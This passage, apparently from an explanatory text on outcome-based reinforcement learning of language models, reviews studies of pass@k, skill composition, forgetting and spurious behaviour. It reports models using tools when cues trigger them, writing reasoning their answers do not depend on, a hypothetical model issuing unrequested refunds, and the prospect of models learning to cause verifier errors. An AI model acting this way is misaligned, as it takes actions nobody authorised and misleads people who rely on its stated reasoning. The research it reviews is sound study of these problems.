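Foster and colleagues proved that a base model which almost never writes a good answer takes a lot of computation to improve, but their theorem doesn't identify which problems a particular model almost never solves. To find out, researchers give a model the same problem hundreds of times, before and after outcome training. Some have concluded that RLVR only makes a model more reliable at what it could already do. Others have trained models to solve problems that the starting model failed every time.

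### One attempt or many

The usual measure is pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of *k* sampled answers is correct. Suppose a test has two problems, and a base model solves each in 10% of attempts. After training, it solves the first in 90% of attempts and never solves the second.

| Pass@k | 1 attempt | 8 attempts | 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10% | 57% | 99.9% |
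| Trained model | 45% | 50% | 50% |

The trained model is much better for someone who asks once, and worse for someone who can ask 64 times and check every answer.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found roughly this pattern in real models. For mathematics, they compared base models (Llama-3.1-8B and several Qwen2.5 models of 7 to 32 billion weights) with versions that other groups had trained by RLVR. They used six sets of problems and up to 1,024 attempts per problem, and ran similar comparisons in programming and visual reasoning. The trained models did better when *k* was small. As *k* rose into the tens or hundreds, the base models caught up and then usually went ahead. On the Minerva benchmark, the 32-billion-weight base model led by about nine percentage points at 128 attempts.

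After training, the models also solved few problems that they had not solved before. On the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME, a base model with seven billion weights solved 23 at least once. Its trained version solved 19, all among those 23. In a sample of programming problems, the starting model solved 23 and the trained model solved 20, including only one that the starting model had not solved.

Yue and colleagues infer that RLVR makes the base model more likely to write correct solutions that it already produces occasionally, but adds no new ones. They contrast this with distillation, in which a model learns from a stronger model's written solutions. A model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 scored well above its base model at every *k*.

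The base models' lead is less uniform than the paper's summary suggests. When Yue and colleagues trained one model with six algorithms, all six versions scored between 96.4% and 97.4% on a standard set of mathematics problems with 256 attempts per problem, slightly above the base model's 96.2%. Differences this small are weak evidence of new ability, but they don't show a loss.

### Objections to pass@k

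Lucky guesses can inflate pass@k. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses per problem would include the right answer on 64% of the problems. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind the base model's rare successes. They could judge six of the hardest AIME problems it solved, and for five of them they found at least one answer with sound reasoning. The base models also caught up in programming, where guessing a program that passes every test is close to impossible.

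Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) raise a different objection in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*. Given enough attempts, base models can already solve most of the problems in the usual tests, perhaps because they learned from similar ones, so RLVR has little to add there. An average over easy and hard problems can therefore hide a real gain on the hard ones.

Researchers also disagree about what counts as an ability. A language model gives every possible text some probability, so any model would eventually solve any problem if it had enough attempts. Yue and colleagues reply that their base models succeed within a practical number of attempts. But someone who samples 1,000 answers still has to recognise the right one, and outside mathematics and programming there is often no way to do that. A solution that turns up once in 1,000 attempts is therefore of little use to most users.

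### Learning to combine known skills

To control what a model had learned beforehand, Yuan and colleagues wrote 25 functions that transform a string of characters and gave them meaningless names. One, func_16, removes adjacent duplicate characters, so "aab" becomes "ab". They first taught Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct what each function does. Then they hid the definitions and trained the model by RLVR to predict the functions' output.

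Training on single functions brought accuracy on them to about 90%. If combining functions only required applying each one correctly, accuracy would have been about 81% on pairs and 73% on triples. It was below 25% on pairs and close to zero on triples.

Training on pairs worked much better, raising accuracy on triples from 5% to about 30% and on chains of four from 1% to about 15%. The tests used functions that had not appeared during RLVR, so the model can't have memorised the combinations. Mistakes such as ignoring one of the functions became much rarer, and 55% of the remaining failures came from applying a single function wrongly. Training the model to imitate correct solutions to the same pairs improved accuracy on triples by less than one percentage point.

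The skill also carried over to Countdown, a puzzle in which players combine given numbers to reach a target. A model that knew the basic steps of Countdown, but had practised combining steps only on strings, solved 35% of puzzles at the third level of difficulty.

These experiments reproduce the findings on both sides of the dispute over pass@k. On single functions and pairs, where the base model already did well, RLVR mostly made existing solutions more frequent. On longer chains, the base model failed even with many attempts, and the trained model did much better.

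A model still needs to succeed sometimes, so that there is something to reward, before it can learn to combine skills. In *Compositional Self-Improvement*, a 2026 paper on a similar task, a model trained with RLVR alone stayed below 3% accuracy on chains of four string functions through 80 million tokens of training. A supervised warm-up on combined examples brought accuracy to about 40%, and RLVR then raised it to about 50%.

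*Composition-RL* (2026) tested larger models, with 4 to 30 billion weights. Its method joins existing problems into longer ones that a verifier can still check. Models trained on joined pairs did better on joined triples than models trained on the original problems. Accuracy was 69.4% compared with 40.3% for the smallest model, and 78.4% compared with 58.5% for the largest. These figures are averages over eight attempts, so they don't show whether the models could have solved the same triples before training, given hundreds of attempts.

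How the steps of a solution fit together also affects how well models learn it. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, trained models on Countdown arithmetic puzzles and represented each solution as a tree of smaller calculations. The models learned to solve puzzles with more numbers than they had trained on, including some that needed trees of unfamiliar shapes. They learned trees whose two halves were similar in size before deep, lopsided ones. They stayed unreliable on trees that grew mainly to the right, even compared with other trees of the same depth.

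### When better steps are enough

More reliable steps can make a long chain far more likely to succeed, as in the 50-step example earlier. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* argues that a model can gain new abilities this way without practising combinations. If a model gets each of ten independent steps right 80% of the time, the whole solution succeeds 11% of the time (0.8¹⁰). At 95% per step, it succeeds 60% of the time.

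The paper tests this on four invented systems of symbols, including arithmetic written in a cipher and turns of a Rubik's cube. Llama, Qwen and Gemma models were trained only on single operations, then attempted chains of two to five operations. Before training, a model had failed some of these chains in all 128 attempts. After training, the models solved 22.6% of those chains at least once in eight attempts, and their average success rate on the ones they solved was 60%.

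A model that solves a problem 1% of the time has a 28% chance of failing 128 attempts in a row, so the model could probably solve some of these chains occasionally from the start. An increase to 60% is still far too large to be luck.

Yuan and colleagues found almost no such benefit from practising single functions, probably because the tasks differ. A chain in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* repeats one kind of operation, which the model has just practised, and each result feeds into the next. The string task requires the model to recall several different functions and apply them in the right order. Getting better at single steps is enough only if the model already knows how to combine them.

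By the same arithmetic, accuracy on a combined question can rise by more than accuracy on its component skills. If accuracy on each of two steps rises from 80% to 90%, accuracy on the pair rises from 64% to 81%, a gain of 17 points. *TimeThink* (2026), which trained a model to answer questions about series of measurements, mistakenly assumes that this cannot happen. During RLVR, the model gained 18 points on one kind of combined question and 10 on the component skills, and the paper concludes that it must have learned something about combining skills. That conclusion may still be right, since another kind of combined question gained only four points from a similar improvement in its components.

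### New shortcuts from old steps

Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, built a task in which they could check every step. They trained a small network from scratch on an invented grammar, where a short string such as "dff" can contract to a single letter such as "b", and a letter can expand again. The network first learned from random chains of these rewrites. They then had it contract a long string to one letter, and rewarded it only for ending on the right letter in the right format. They allowed 256 tokens per attempt, too few to solve the harder problems one contraction at a time.

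The base model solved none of the 32 problems in the two hardest groups, even with 1,024 attempts at each. After training with GRPO, the model could solve problems in both groups within 16 attempts.

The model's recorded rewrites show that training at first mainly strengthened single contractions. From around iteration 5,000, the model increasingly merged several contractions into one step. For example, if "ae" contracts to "c" and "bc" contracts to "a", then "bae" can become "a" in one step. These merged steps overtook single contractions at around iteration 12,500. By the end, most of the merged steps in the model's answers had already appeared at earlier checkpoints.

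The researchers also trained a version by imitating its own successful rollouts. This version improved faster at first and then levelled off. It tried many shortcuts too, but most of them broke the rules of the grammar. If a rollout contains an invalid rewrite and still ends on the right letter, imitation copies the invalid rewrite along with everything else. GRPO compares successes with failures on the same problem. Roughly speaking, it strengthens a feature in proportion to

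(share of successes that contain it) − (share of failures that contain it),

so it suppresses rewrites that usually lead to failure. It would not suppress an idle habit like H, which appeared in 60% of the successful rollouts in the earlier table and 42% of the failed ones.

Abdulsalam and colleagues repeated the experiment with Qwen3-4B, which had to simplify logic circuits. They first showed the model how to remove one gate at a time. It then rarely solved circuits too long for its token limit, even with 1,024 attempts. After RLVR, it solved 57 of 160 such circuits within 16 attempts, and every solution used at least one valid shortcut. It also correctly applied a related shortcut that training had never required on seven of nine circuits.

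This is good evidence that outcome training can build procedures that the starting model almost never produces, though the new procedures are closely related to the old ones. The token limit kept the model from solving the harder problems. With a higher limit, it might have solved some of them one step at a time.

In *Select and Improve*, Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) saw no new strategies emerge. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on arithmetic with scrambled names for the numbers. Some problems gave a starting number and a list of operations and asked for the result. Others gave the result instead and asked for the starting number. A model can work forwards through the operations or undo them from the end, and each method suits one kind of problem.

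A model that had seen only forward solutions levelled off at about 60% on longer problems, and one that had seen only backward solutions levelled off at about 50%. A model that had seen a random mixture of the two reached at least 95%. Most of its improvement came from learning which method to use for each problem, and a smaller part came from carrying out the methods more accurately.

The two sets of findings are compatible. A model that often makes two contractions in a row will occasionally merge them by chance, and the reward can then strengthen the merged step. Working backwards, however, is not a shortened form of working forwards. A model trained 20 times on 2,048 forward solutions has presumably almost stopped producing anything else, so RLVR has no backward solution to reward.

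Earlier training also affects which shortcuts a network can learn. When Abdulsalam and colleagues pretrained the network on data in which contractions rarely followed one another, RLVR never reliably produced merged steps. Adding more contractions to the data without putting them in sequence didn't help.

Longer training may extend the range of problems a model can solve. In the 2025 ProRL project, Nvidia researchers trained a model with 1.5 billion weights for more than 2,000 steps on mathematics, programming, science and logic puzzles. They reported that it solved some problems that the starting model had failed in every attempt. The gains were largest where the starting model was weakest, and on some mathematics tests pass@k stayed flat or fell.

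### How far this is accumulation

Accumulation, as defined earlier, requires that earlier gains last and that later gains depend on them. Making individual steps more reliable meets part of this definition. In the ten-step example, raising the last step from 80% to 95% adds two percentage points to the success rate if the other nine steps are at 80%, but 9.5 points, almost five times as much, if they have already reached 95%. However, the steps could have improved in any order, and none of them is built from another.

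The merged contractions are a better case, because the model built them from simpler steps and kept using them. The experiment with rearranged pretraining data is somewhat like the removal tests in Avida, since removing the sequences of contractions also removed the shortcuts. However, it removed something the network had learned in pretraining rather than a gain from RLVR. A more direct test would block one of the shortcuts found during RLVR and check whether later shortcuts that contain it still appear.

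The string experiments have the same limitation, because RLVR taught the model to combine individual functions it had learned in an earlier stage. Both studies therefore support accumulation across two stages of training. There is much less evidence for a long series of gains within RLVR, each building on the last.

### Narrowing and forgetting

Gradient training doesn't reject harmful updates, so a model keeps an ability only if the updates happen to leave it intact. Yue and colleagues tracked one harmful effect by testing a model with seven billion weights at four points in its training on competition mathematics.

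| Training steps | Training problems, 1 attempt | Training problems, 256 attempts | New problems, 1 attempt | New problems, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Over the first 150 training steps, accuracy on new problems more than doubled, while the share of them the model could solve in 256 attempts fell by less than a point. Over the next 300 steps, accuracy rose by another 16 points on the training problems but by only three on new ones, and the share of new problems solvable in 256 attempts fell by more than four points. A developer who watched only the training score would have seen steady progress and might have continued well after most of the benefit had come.

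The losses occur partly because a trained model's answers are less varied. Yue and colleagues increased the randomness when sampling from trained models until their output was about as varied as the base model's. The trained models then did slightly better at large *k*, but still worse than the base model. Sampling 32 answers per problem during training instead of eight also helped a little.

Less variety can also hold back later learning, because a model that always writes the same wrong solution gives GRPO nothing to compare.

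Besides narrowing, which affects rare solutions, training can damage skills that a model had mastered. In *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, Llama and Gemma models improved greatly on single operations they had been bad at, but got noticeably worse on some they had been good at. Qwen models lost much less. The paper points out that RLVR maximises average reward, which allows gains on some problems to outweigh losses on others. If the success rate rises by ten percentage points on 90 problems and falls by 50 on ten others, the average still rises by four.

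Supervised training on somebody else's answers seems to make a model forget more than reinforcement learning does. In *RL's Razor* (2025), Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal compared the two at equal performance on a new task and found that reinforcement learning preserved more of the model's earlier abilities. The amount of forgetting depended on how far training had moved the model's probabilities on the new task. A supervised model has to imitate the answers it gets, however different they are from its own. Reinforcement learning trains on answers that the current model already gives some probability, so it tends to find a solution close to where it started. This fits Mukherjee and colleagues' finding that reinforcement learning leaves most weights unchanged.

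A model that forgets less can still lose some abilities, and tests of average accuracy can miss losses that pass@k detects. The result is encouraging for premise 5 mainly because the training method itself tends to reduce forgetting, without anyone needing to know which abilities to protect.

A network can also lose the ability to learn, which researchers call loss of plasticity. Dohare and colleagues reported in *Nature* in 2024 that networks trained on a long sequence of tasks became worse at learning new ones, until they did no better than a shallow network. Some units had stopped responding to any input, and some weights had grown very large. Resetting a few little-used units at regular intervals prevented the decline. The result is a reason for concern about very long training, but it is weak evidence about present models, because the networks were small and went through far more task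 changes than a language model does in a typical RLVR run.

### Keeping an archive of programs

A search system can avoid forgetting by storing its results outside the network. AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, searches for computer programs that score well on a task. A language model proposes changes to an existing program, an automatic test scores the new version, and a database stores promising programs. The system uses programs from the database in its next prompts, so a good program can serve as a starting point many rounds later.

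This is mutate-and-keep search with a language model supplying the changes. The database keeps a variety of programs, not only the current best, so the search can return to an idea that looked weak at first. Avida's populations similarly preserved the harmful mutation that led to EQU.

AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4-by-4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the best previous method, from 1969. It also produced a short rule for assigning jobs to machines in Google's data centres, which recovers about 0.7% of the company's computing capacity. Google preferred this rule to one from deep reinforcement learning, partly because engineers could read and fix it.

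An archive of readable programs makes accumulation much easier to check, because a researcher can trace a program's ancestors, delete a part and run the test again. Reading a program shows much of its mechanism, though it doesn't always explain why the program works, as with the valve rule at the chemical plant. However, the method needs an automatic test for every task. The search also doesn't change the language model's weights, so what it discovers on one problem stays in the database and doesn't make the model better at the next.

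### What small models can say about frontier systems

Nearly all of the experiments in this section used models with between 1.5 and 32 billion weights, and many of the training runs were short. The models in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* trained for 100 steps and the one in the table above for 450, compared with 10,400 for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. The amount of work per step varies, but the gap is wide. Yue and colleagues leave open whether much more RLVR would eventually take a model beyond what its base model can do. They also suggest that training in which a model acts, sees the result and tries again might lead to solutions that a model would never reach by giving single answers.

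Results also vary between model families of similar size. Qwen models forgot less than Llama and Gemma models in the same experiment, and some Qwen models improve even when the rewards are random. A finding from one family may therefore reflect what that family learned in pretraining.

The leading companies publish little about their training data or methods and usually don't release the base model. Outsiders can't run the comparison that Yue and colleagues made, because it requires hundreds of samples from the same model before and after RLVR. A better score from a new release could come from RLVR, a better base model, more supervised examples or better tools.

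Conclusions that follow from the update rule, such as the need for at least an occasional success, apply to models of any size, but numbers measured on small models are much less likely to hold for larger ones. A larger base model has more skills that RLVR could combine, and it also solves more problems before RLVR begins, so experiments on small models can't show whether combining or sharpening contributes more in frontier models.

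## Right outcomes reached for the wrong reasons

Premise 3, attribution, requires training to reinforce what contributed to a good result and not what merely accompanied it. GRPO partly did this in the grammar experiment, but useless steps can still survive training, sometimes even when they lower the score. Philosophers of biology have a precise way to distinguish contributing from accompanying.

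### Selection of and selection for

In a 1984 book, the philosopher Elliott Sober used his young son's toy to explain the difference between the objects a process selects and the property it selects them for. The toy is a closed cylinder containing balls of different sizes and a stack of discs, with larger holes in the upper discs than in the lower ones. When a child shakes it, the smallest balls end up at the bottom. If all the smallest balls are green, only green balls reach the bottom, but the toy has selected them for their size rather than their colour.

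According to *Fodor's Bubbe Meise Against Darwinism* (Sober, 2008), there is selection *of* a trait if individuals that have it do better on average than those that lack it, and selection *for* the trait only if having it causes them to do better. The idle habit H spread because it often occurred together with the useful step A, so there was selection *of* H but not selection *for* it.

The philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Massimo Piattelli-Palmarini argued that natural selection can't distinguish between two traits that always occur together. Hearts pump blood and make a thumping noise, so any process that spreads one trait spreads the other. Sober (2010), in *Natural Selection, Causality, and Laws*, replies that selection for a trait is a causal fact, which holds whether or not any mind is involved. A biologist can discover it by muffling the heart without stopping it,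 or stopping the pumping but keeping the noise, and seeing how the animal fares. Geneticists similarly test two genes that always occur together by disabling each one separately and then both.

Both arguments apply to outcome training. In the game mentioned earlier, running right and going for the coin earned the same reward during training, but a researcher can separate such features afterwards and see which one the behaviour follows.

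### Skinner's pigeons

In 1948 the psychologist B. F. Skinner put hungry pigeons in a cage where a hopper offered food for five seconds at regular intervals, whatever the birds did. Six of the eight developed routines distinct enough for two observers to agree on how often each occurred. One bird turned counter-clockwise two or three times between feedings, another kept thrusting its head into an upper corner of the cage, and two swung their heads and bodies like pendulums. Skinner called this behaviour superstitious. On his account, the food strengthened whatever a bird happened to be doing when the food arrived, so the bird was more likely to be doing the same thing at the next feeding.

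Staddon and Simmelhag (1971), in *The "Superstition" Experiment*, repeated the procedure and watched the birds more closely. Steele (2019), in *Superstition Experiment (Staddon and Simmelhag 1971)*, describes one bird that at first kept its head in the food magazine for more than 90% of the time just before food arrived. By Skinner's account this habit should have lasted, because it came closest to eating. After seven sessions the bird abruptly switched to pecking the magazine wall, which remained its main response for the next 29 sessions. The other five birds made a similar switch. Pecking had been uncommon until then, so food can hardly have strengthened it by happening to follow it. More likely, the birds pecked because pigeons tend to do so when they expect food.

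A letter in APS Observer's *Letter/Observer Forum* argues that the routines of Skinner's birds were less individual than he thought, and that animals reliably learn a response only if it makes a reward more likely. The baseline in REINFORCE has a similar effect on average. If the reward arrives whatever the system does, no action has an advantage, so only chance variation can make any action more likely.

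The pigeons' behaviour is therefore weak evidence that accidental rewards create habits. It is better evidence that useless behaviour can persist when it does the animal no harm, and that the form of this behaviour may come from tendencies the animal already had.

### The agent that ran to the corner

Bontrager, Khalifa and colleagues (2019), in *"Superstition" in the Network*, found a similar routine in neural networks trained to play games. They used games designed so that the obvious rewards lead away from the best strategy. In one of them, Invest, the player collects a few coins and can then hand points to three bankers, who disappear and later return with more:

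| Banker | Points taken | Points returned | Delay in time steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green | 3 | 5 | 30 |
| Red | 7 | 15 | 60 |
| Blue | 5 | 10 | 90 |

The best strategy is to invest with all three bankers as often as possible. The researchers trained five agents with A2C, which, like PPO, uses a second network to predict rewards. Early in training, the agents ran into all three bankers by accident and scored fairly well. But each payment counted as an immediate loss, so they learned to avoid the blue banker, then the red one and finally the green one. Later they began paying the green banker again, and all five ended up paying him, running to a corner on the far right, waiting there until he returned, then running back to pay him again.

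Running to the corner has no effect on the payment, and the agent could have reinvested sooner by waiting next to the banker. Bontrager and colleagues compare the routine to those of Skinner's pigeons. They suggest that the agent first wandered off after investing, happened to be in the corner when its reward arrived, and then had little pressure to change.

The researchers also noticed that the run takes about as long as the banker's absence. The agent may therefore have used its position as a clock, because being in the far corner after a payment meant that the reward was due. This would explain why all five agents chose a corner on the far right, whether top or bottom. Five separate accidents would probably have varied more. If the clock explanation is correct, going to the corner didn't help the agent play the game, but it did help it learn to connect a payment with a reward that came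 30 steps later. The researchers suggest that on a larger board the agent might also have learned to use the slower bankers. Testing this would help to distinguish between the two explanations.

The routine survived even though it lowered the score. An agent that stopped running to the corner would have scored higher only if it still came back at the right time, which may have been difficult without the routine to time its return. The trained agents averaged 69.6 points. Of six planning programs that could simulate the results of their moves, the best averaged 190, but the other five scored below 18.

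### A cue that triggers the wrong tool

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Tool Use*, separated a routine from the features that might have sustained it, which the corner study didn't do. They used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a language model with seven billion weights, and let it call two tools while answering, a web search and a program that runs Python code. They trained it with GRPO on 500 factual questions that typically benefit from a search and 500 mathematics problems that typically benefit from Python, rewarding only correct final answers.

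In each training run, researchers added a different cue to every factual question and left the mathematics problems unchanged. One cue imitated a label from a web index, "Source: [WEB_INDEX_742]". Another was the tag "[REFERENCE]", and a third was an instruction to put the final answer between answer tags. None of these cues affects whether a question requires a search.

After training, the researchers gave the model mathematics problems that searching does not help solve, each once with the cue and once without. Because the problem was the same both times, the difference in how often the model searched measures the effect of the cue. The problems came from DeepMath, which also supplied the training problems, and GSM8K, a set of school problems not used in training.

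| Cue | DeepMath searches, with cue | DeepMath searches, without | GSM8K searches, with cue | GSM8K searches, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web-index label | 22.6% | 2.7% | 40.1% | 0.9% |
| "[REFERENCE]" tag | 9.5% | 1.8% | 21.3% | 1.2% |
| Answer-tag instruction | 23.4% | 1.7% | 9.5% | 0.0% |

Before training, the model searched on at most 0.4% of these problems, with or without a cue. After the model was trained on the same questions without cues, adding a cue to a test problem raised the search rate by no more than 1.8 percentage points. The habit therefore came from training with cues.

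This can happen because of how the GRPO update works. All eight rollouts for a factual question contain the cue. If the rollouts that search succeed more often, the update makes searching more likely on similar prompts. In training, those prompts are both factual questions and prompts with the cue, like the balls that are both small and green. The reward is the same whether the network learns to search because the question is factual or because the cue is present.

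An unneeded search can survive training because the model can ignore the results and still answer correctly. The reward is 1 with or without the search, so the updates don't discourage searching. An even simpler reason in these runs is that the cue never appeared on a mathematics problem during training, so the model was never trained on a case where following it was useless.

Yang and colleagues also varied the share of training prompts with the answer-tag cue that were factual questions. At 80%, the cue still raised the search rate on DeepMath by 11.7 points, compared with 21.7 at 100%. The effect disappeared at 70% and was small at 60% and 50%. A moderate number of counterexamples may therefore be enough to prevent the habit, although each figure comes from a single training run, so the exact threshold could be due to chance.

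The cues sometimes affected accuracy too. On GSM8K, the model trained with the answer-tag cue got 81.6% right when the cue was present and 93.4% when it wasn't. The web-index label lowered accuracy by only 1.4 points, even though it triggered about four times as many searches, so unneeded searches can't fully explain the lower accuracy.

In other runs, the researchers added cues that suggest code, such as the header of a Python notebook, to the mathematics problems. The model did not learn from these cues to use Python on factual questions, probably because training improved its accuracy only on factual questions. That accuracy rose from about 45% to 75% over the 30 training steps, while accuracy on mathematics stayed between 45% and 50%. A model is unlikely to associate a cue with a tool if training isn't making it use the tool more successfully.

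The cue also seems to need a plausible connection to the tool. When the code cues were added to the factual questions instead, they raised the search rate on mathematics by 3.5 points at most. The model's earlier training on text presumably made it easier to associate searching with "web index" than with "Python notebook". Yang and colleagues suggest that models may become more vulnerable to such habits as they get better at using tools. That is plausible, but their evidence comes from one model, two kinds of question and one run per condition.

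Subtracting 0.5 from the reward for each unnecessary tool call, as judged by another model, GPT-5 Nano, largely removed the habit. The search rate on mathematics fell to 0.3% or less, with or without the cue. On GSM8K, accuracy with the answer-tag cue present was 91.8%. The penalty can't have punished the habit directly, because the cue still never appeared on a mathematics problem in training. The model may have learned to distinguish questions that need a search from those that don't, or just to search less. The published results for this version cover only mathematics, so they don't show whether it still searched when it should have. The penalty also brings some understanding back into training, because the judge has to identify which questions need a search.

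### Reasoning that does no work

Outcome rewards don't score a model's written reasoning either. Yu and colleagues used two measures of how useful that reasoning is.

The first, dependence, comes from the test described earlier, in which the researchers cut the reasoning short and made the model answer. If *p*ₖ is the probability, after *k* tokens of reasoning, of the answer that the model gave after all *T* tokens, the score is

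dependence = (1/*T*) Σ JS(*p*ₖ, *p*_T),

where the sum runs over every cutting point and JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. Measured in bits, a change from 10% to 90% counts as 0.53 and a change from 90% to 95% as less than 0.01. A score near zero usually means that the model had practically settled on its answer before it began to write.

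The second measure, sufficiency, is whether the reasoning is complete enough for someone else to use. The researchers deleted the answer from the reasoning and had another model, GPT-4o-mini, follow the reasoning to a conclusion, once with the original question and once without it. The score is 1 if GPT-4o-mini gave the same answer both times and 0 otherwise. The test is lenient because reasoning can skip steps and still pass.

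The researchers trained the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-3B on each of 40 tasks, such as rotating grids of numbers, counting letters and solving equations. During RLVR, dependence fell on 19 tasks and sufficiency fell on 17. By the end, 18 tasks had a dependence score below 0.1. Scores that started low rarely rose. In one extreme case, a Llama model of similar size, trained on a number puzzle called futoshiki, ended up writing only "reasoning process here", a phrase from its instructions, in place of its reasoning.

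A low dependence score alone can mislead. If a model solves a problem in its first few lines and spends the rest of its reasoning checking the answer, most cuts to the reasoning will make no difference and the average will be low. So Yu and colleagues also trained models to answer without reasoning first. On tasks where both scores ended below 0.15, the models that wrote out their reasoning were about five percentage points less accurate on average than those that answered directly. On tasks where at least one score ended higher, they were 18 points more accurate. The scores therefore do seem to identify tasks where reasoning helped little.

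### Two ways to make reasoning useful

For eight tasks where both scores were close to zero, Yu and colleagues first trained the model to imitate reasoning written by a stronger model, o3-mini, and then applied RLVR as before. They left the final answers out of the imitation training, so the model learned how to approach the tasks without practising the answers.

| Expert examples before RLVR | Final dependence | Final sufficiency |
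|---|---|---|
| None | about 0.05 | below 0.1 |
| 2 or 8 | 0.18 to 0.28 | 0.45 to 0.5 |
| 64 | about 0.4 | about 0.65 |
| 512 | about 0.4 | about 0.75 |

Accuracy levelled off at about 30% without expert examples and reached roughly 50% to 63% with the larger sets. Useful reasoning would therefore have earned more reward than the idle reasoning the model produced on these tasks. RLVR alone didn't lead to useful reasoning, probably because the model almost never produced any. The model had converged on answering directly, much as the policy in the one-third example converged on writing 2.

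The other remedy, which needs no expert, is to add the dependence score or the sufficiency score to the reward for a correct answer, with equal weight. Training on either score generally improved both. Accuracy rose more slowly at first than with ordinary RLVR but ended up about the same. A model could raise its sufficiency score by copying the question into its reasoning, so the researchers also scored the reasoning with any paraphrases of the question deleted, and the improvement remained. The extra rewards did not reliably help on tasks the model could almost never solve, because these rewards contain no information about how to solve such tasks.

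These models were all small, with 1.5 to 7 billion weights, and had at most 1,024 tokens for reasoning. The smallest model ended with low scores on most tasks, while the largest ended with high sufficiency on more of them. Models larger than these may therefore behave differently.

### Why correct reasoning can still win

In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Wen, Liu and colleagues argue that rewarding correct answers also improves reasoning, because correct reasoning produces them more often than flawed reasoning does.

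Suppose a share *c* of a model's rollouts contain correct reasoning, and that these succeed with probability α, compared with β for the rest. For large groups, the average weight that GRPO gives to each kind is

correct reasoning: (1 − *c*)(α − β)/σ,

flawed reasoning: −*c*(α − β)/σ,

where σ is the standard deviation of the scores. If α is greater than β, training favours correct reasoning on average.

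This works even if most correct answers come from flawed reasoning. Suppose *c* is 20%, α is 90% and β is 30%. Out of 100 rollouts, the results would be:

| Reasoning | Correct answers | Wrong answers | Average weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 18 | 2 | +0.97 |
| Flawed | 24 | 56 | −0.24 |

Each of the 24 lucky rollouts gets the same positive weight as a rollout with sound reasoning. But the 56 failures outweigh them, so flawed reasoning becomes less common.

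The theorem describes flawed reasoning on average, and a particular flawed method can do better than that average. In this example, 42% of all answers are correct, so a shortcut that works 60% of the time would spread at first. Training would reduce its use only after overall accuracy had passed 60%. If a shortcut worked as often as sound reasoning, training would not favour either. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that their assumption can fail, and that training may then reinforce biases that happen to produce correct answers.

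They tested the argument on Qwen2.5-32B and a version of it that another group had trained with RLVR. They changed pass@k to count an attempt only if a judge, an eight-billion-parameter model, approved both the reasoning and the answer. On the 2024 and 2025 AIME problems, the base model caught up with the trained model under ordinary pass@k, as Yue and colleagues had found. When the reasoning also had to be correct, the trained model stayed ahead at every *k* up to 1,024. Its advantage was much less clear on two easier sets of problems and absent on Minerva, which includes many physics questions.

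This evidence depends on the judge. The researchers had it check each solution several times and inspected some of its decisions by hand, but it might still favour the trained model if it overrated orderly solutions. The final version of Wen and colleagues' paper adds a test that doesn't use the judge. The researchers trained other models to imitate solutions from different stages of RLVR, and found that the models learned better from solutions produced after RLVR. The final version also reports that RLVR improved ordinary pass@k on most versions of a programming benchmark, where lucky guesses are unlikely.

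After 180 steps of their own training run, the model answered most of the easier training problems correctly almost every time, but a substantial share of those correct answers still contained flawed reasoning. Once every rollout for a problem is correct, GRPO gives them all zero weight, so training on that problem can no longer correct the reasoning.

### Do the two studies conflict?

Wen and colleagues measure whether the reasoning is sound, while Yu and colleagues measure whether the answer depends on it and whether someone else could follow it. A model could settle on an answer immediately and then write a sound proof that had no influence on that answer.

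The theorem also fits Yu and colleagues' results fairly well. When a model does just as well by answering directly, good reasoning gives it no advantage, so α and β are nearly equal and training should do little to improve the reasoning. But a model can seldom answer competition problems reliably without working through them. When Yu and colleagues trained a model on the hardest level of a mathematics benchmark, accuracy rose from 11% to 56%, dependence from 0.23 to 0.51 and sufficiency from 0.23 to 0.42. Among their 40 tasks, both measures improved reliably only where accuracy rose by more than 50 points.

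Together, the two studies suggest that outcome training improves reasoning when correct answers require good reasoning and the model already reasons well some of the time. The eight tasks that improved with expert examples probably didn't meet the second condition. Wen and colleagues' claim is therefore too broad if it means that RLVR improves reasoning on every task. Yu and colleagues' results don't show that a large model's reasoning on hard problems contributes little to its answers.

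### When a wrong reason matters

A wrong reason is merely wasteful if the useless behaviour only uses a little extra time or computing power and nobody relies on it. An unneeded web search before a correct answer is usually wasteful in this way. A small penalty for each tool call, like a penalty on length, would discourage such searches in training.

The same mistake is more serious when the tool changes something. Suppose a model answers a customer's question correctly but also issues a refund, because refunds often accompanied successful answers in training. A verifier that checks only the answer would give the response full marks.

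Wrong reasons also matter when people read a model's reasoning to decide whether to trust its answer. If the answer doesn't depend on that reasoning, a reader who finds no mistake in it still learns little about how the model reached the answer. A doctor might check every line of a model's explanation for a diagnosis, even though the model relied on the name of the hospital in the patient's file. Vague reasoning is less deceptive, because the doctor can see that there is nothing to check.

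A model that is right for the wrong reason can also start giving wrong answers when features that coincided in training no longer do, as happened when Yang and colleagues moved their cue to mathematics problems. Wrong reasons can hold back accumulation too, because a shortcut that gives the right answer to a short problem may be useless as part of a longer one, and by then the model may have stopped producing the sound method it could have built on.

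## When the measured outcome is wrong

A model can be right for the wrong reason even with a perfect verifier, and real verifiers also make mistakes. This casts doubt on premise 2, that more useful behaviour tends to score higher. A program that compares answers character by character may reject "0.5" because the answer key has "1/2", and software tests may accept a program that fails on inputs they don't cover. The harm depends less on how often a verifier makes mistakes than on whether the model can learn to cause them.

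### Random errors weaken the signal

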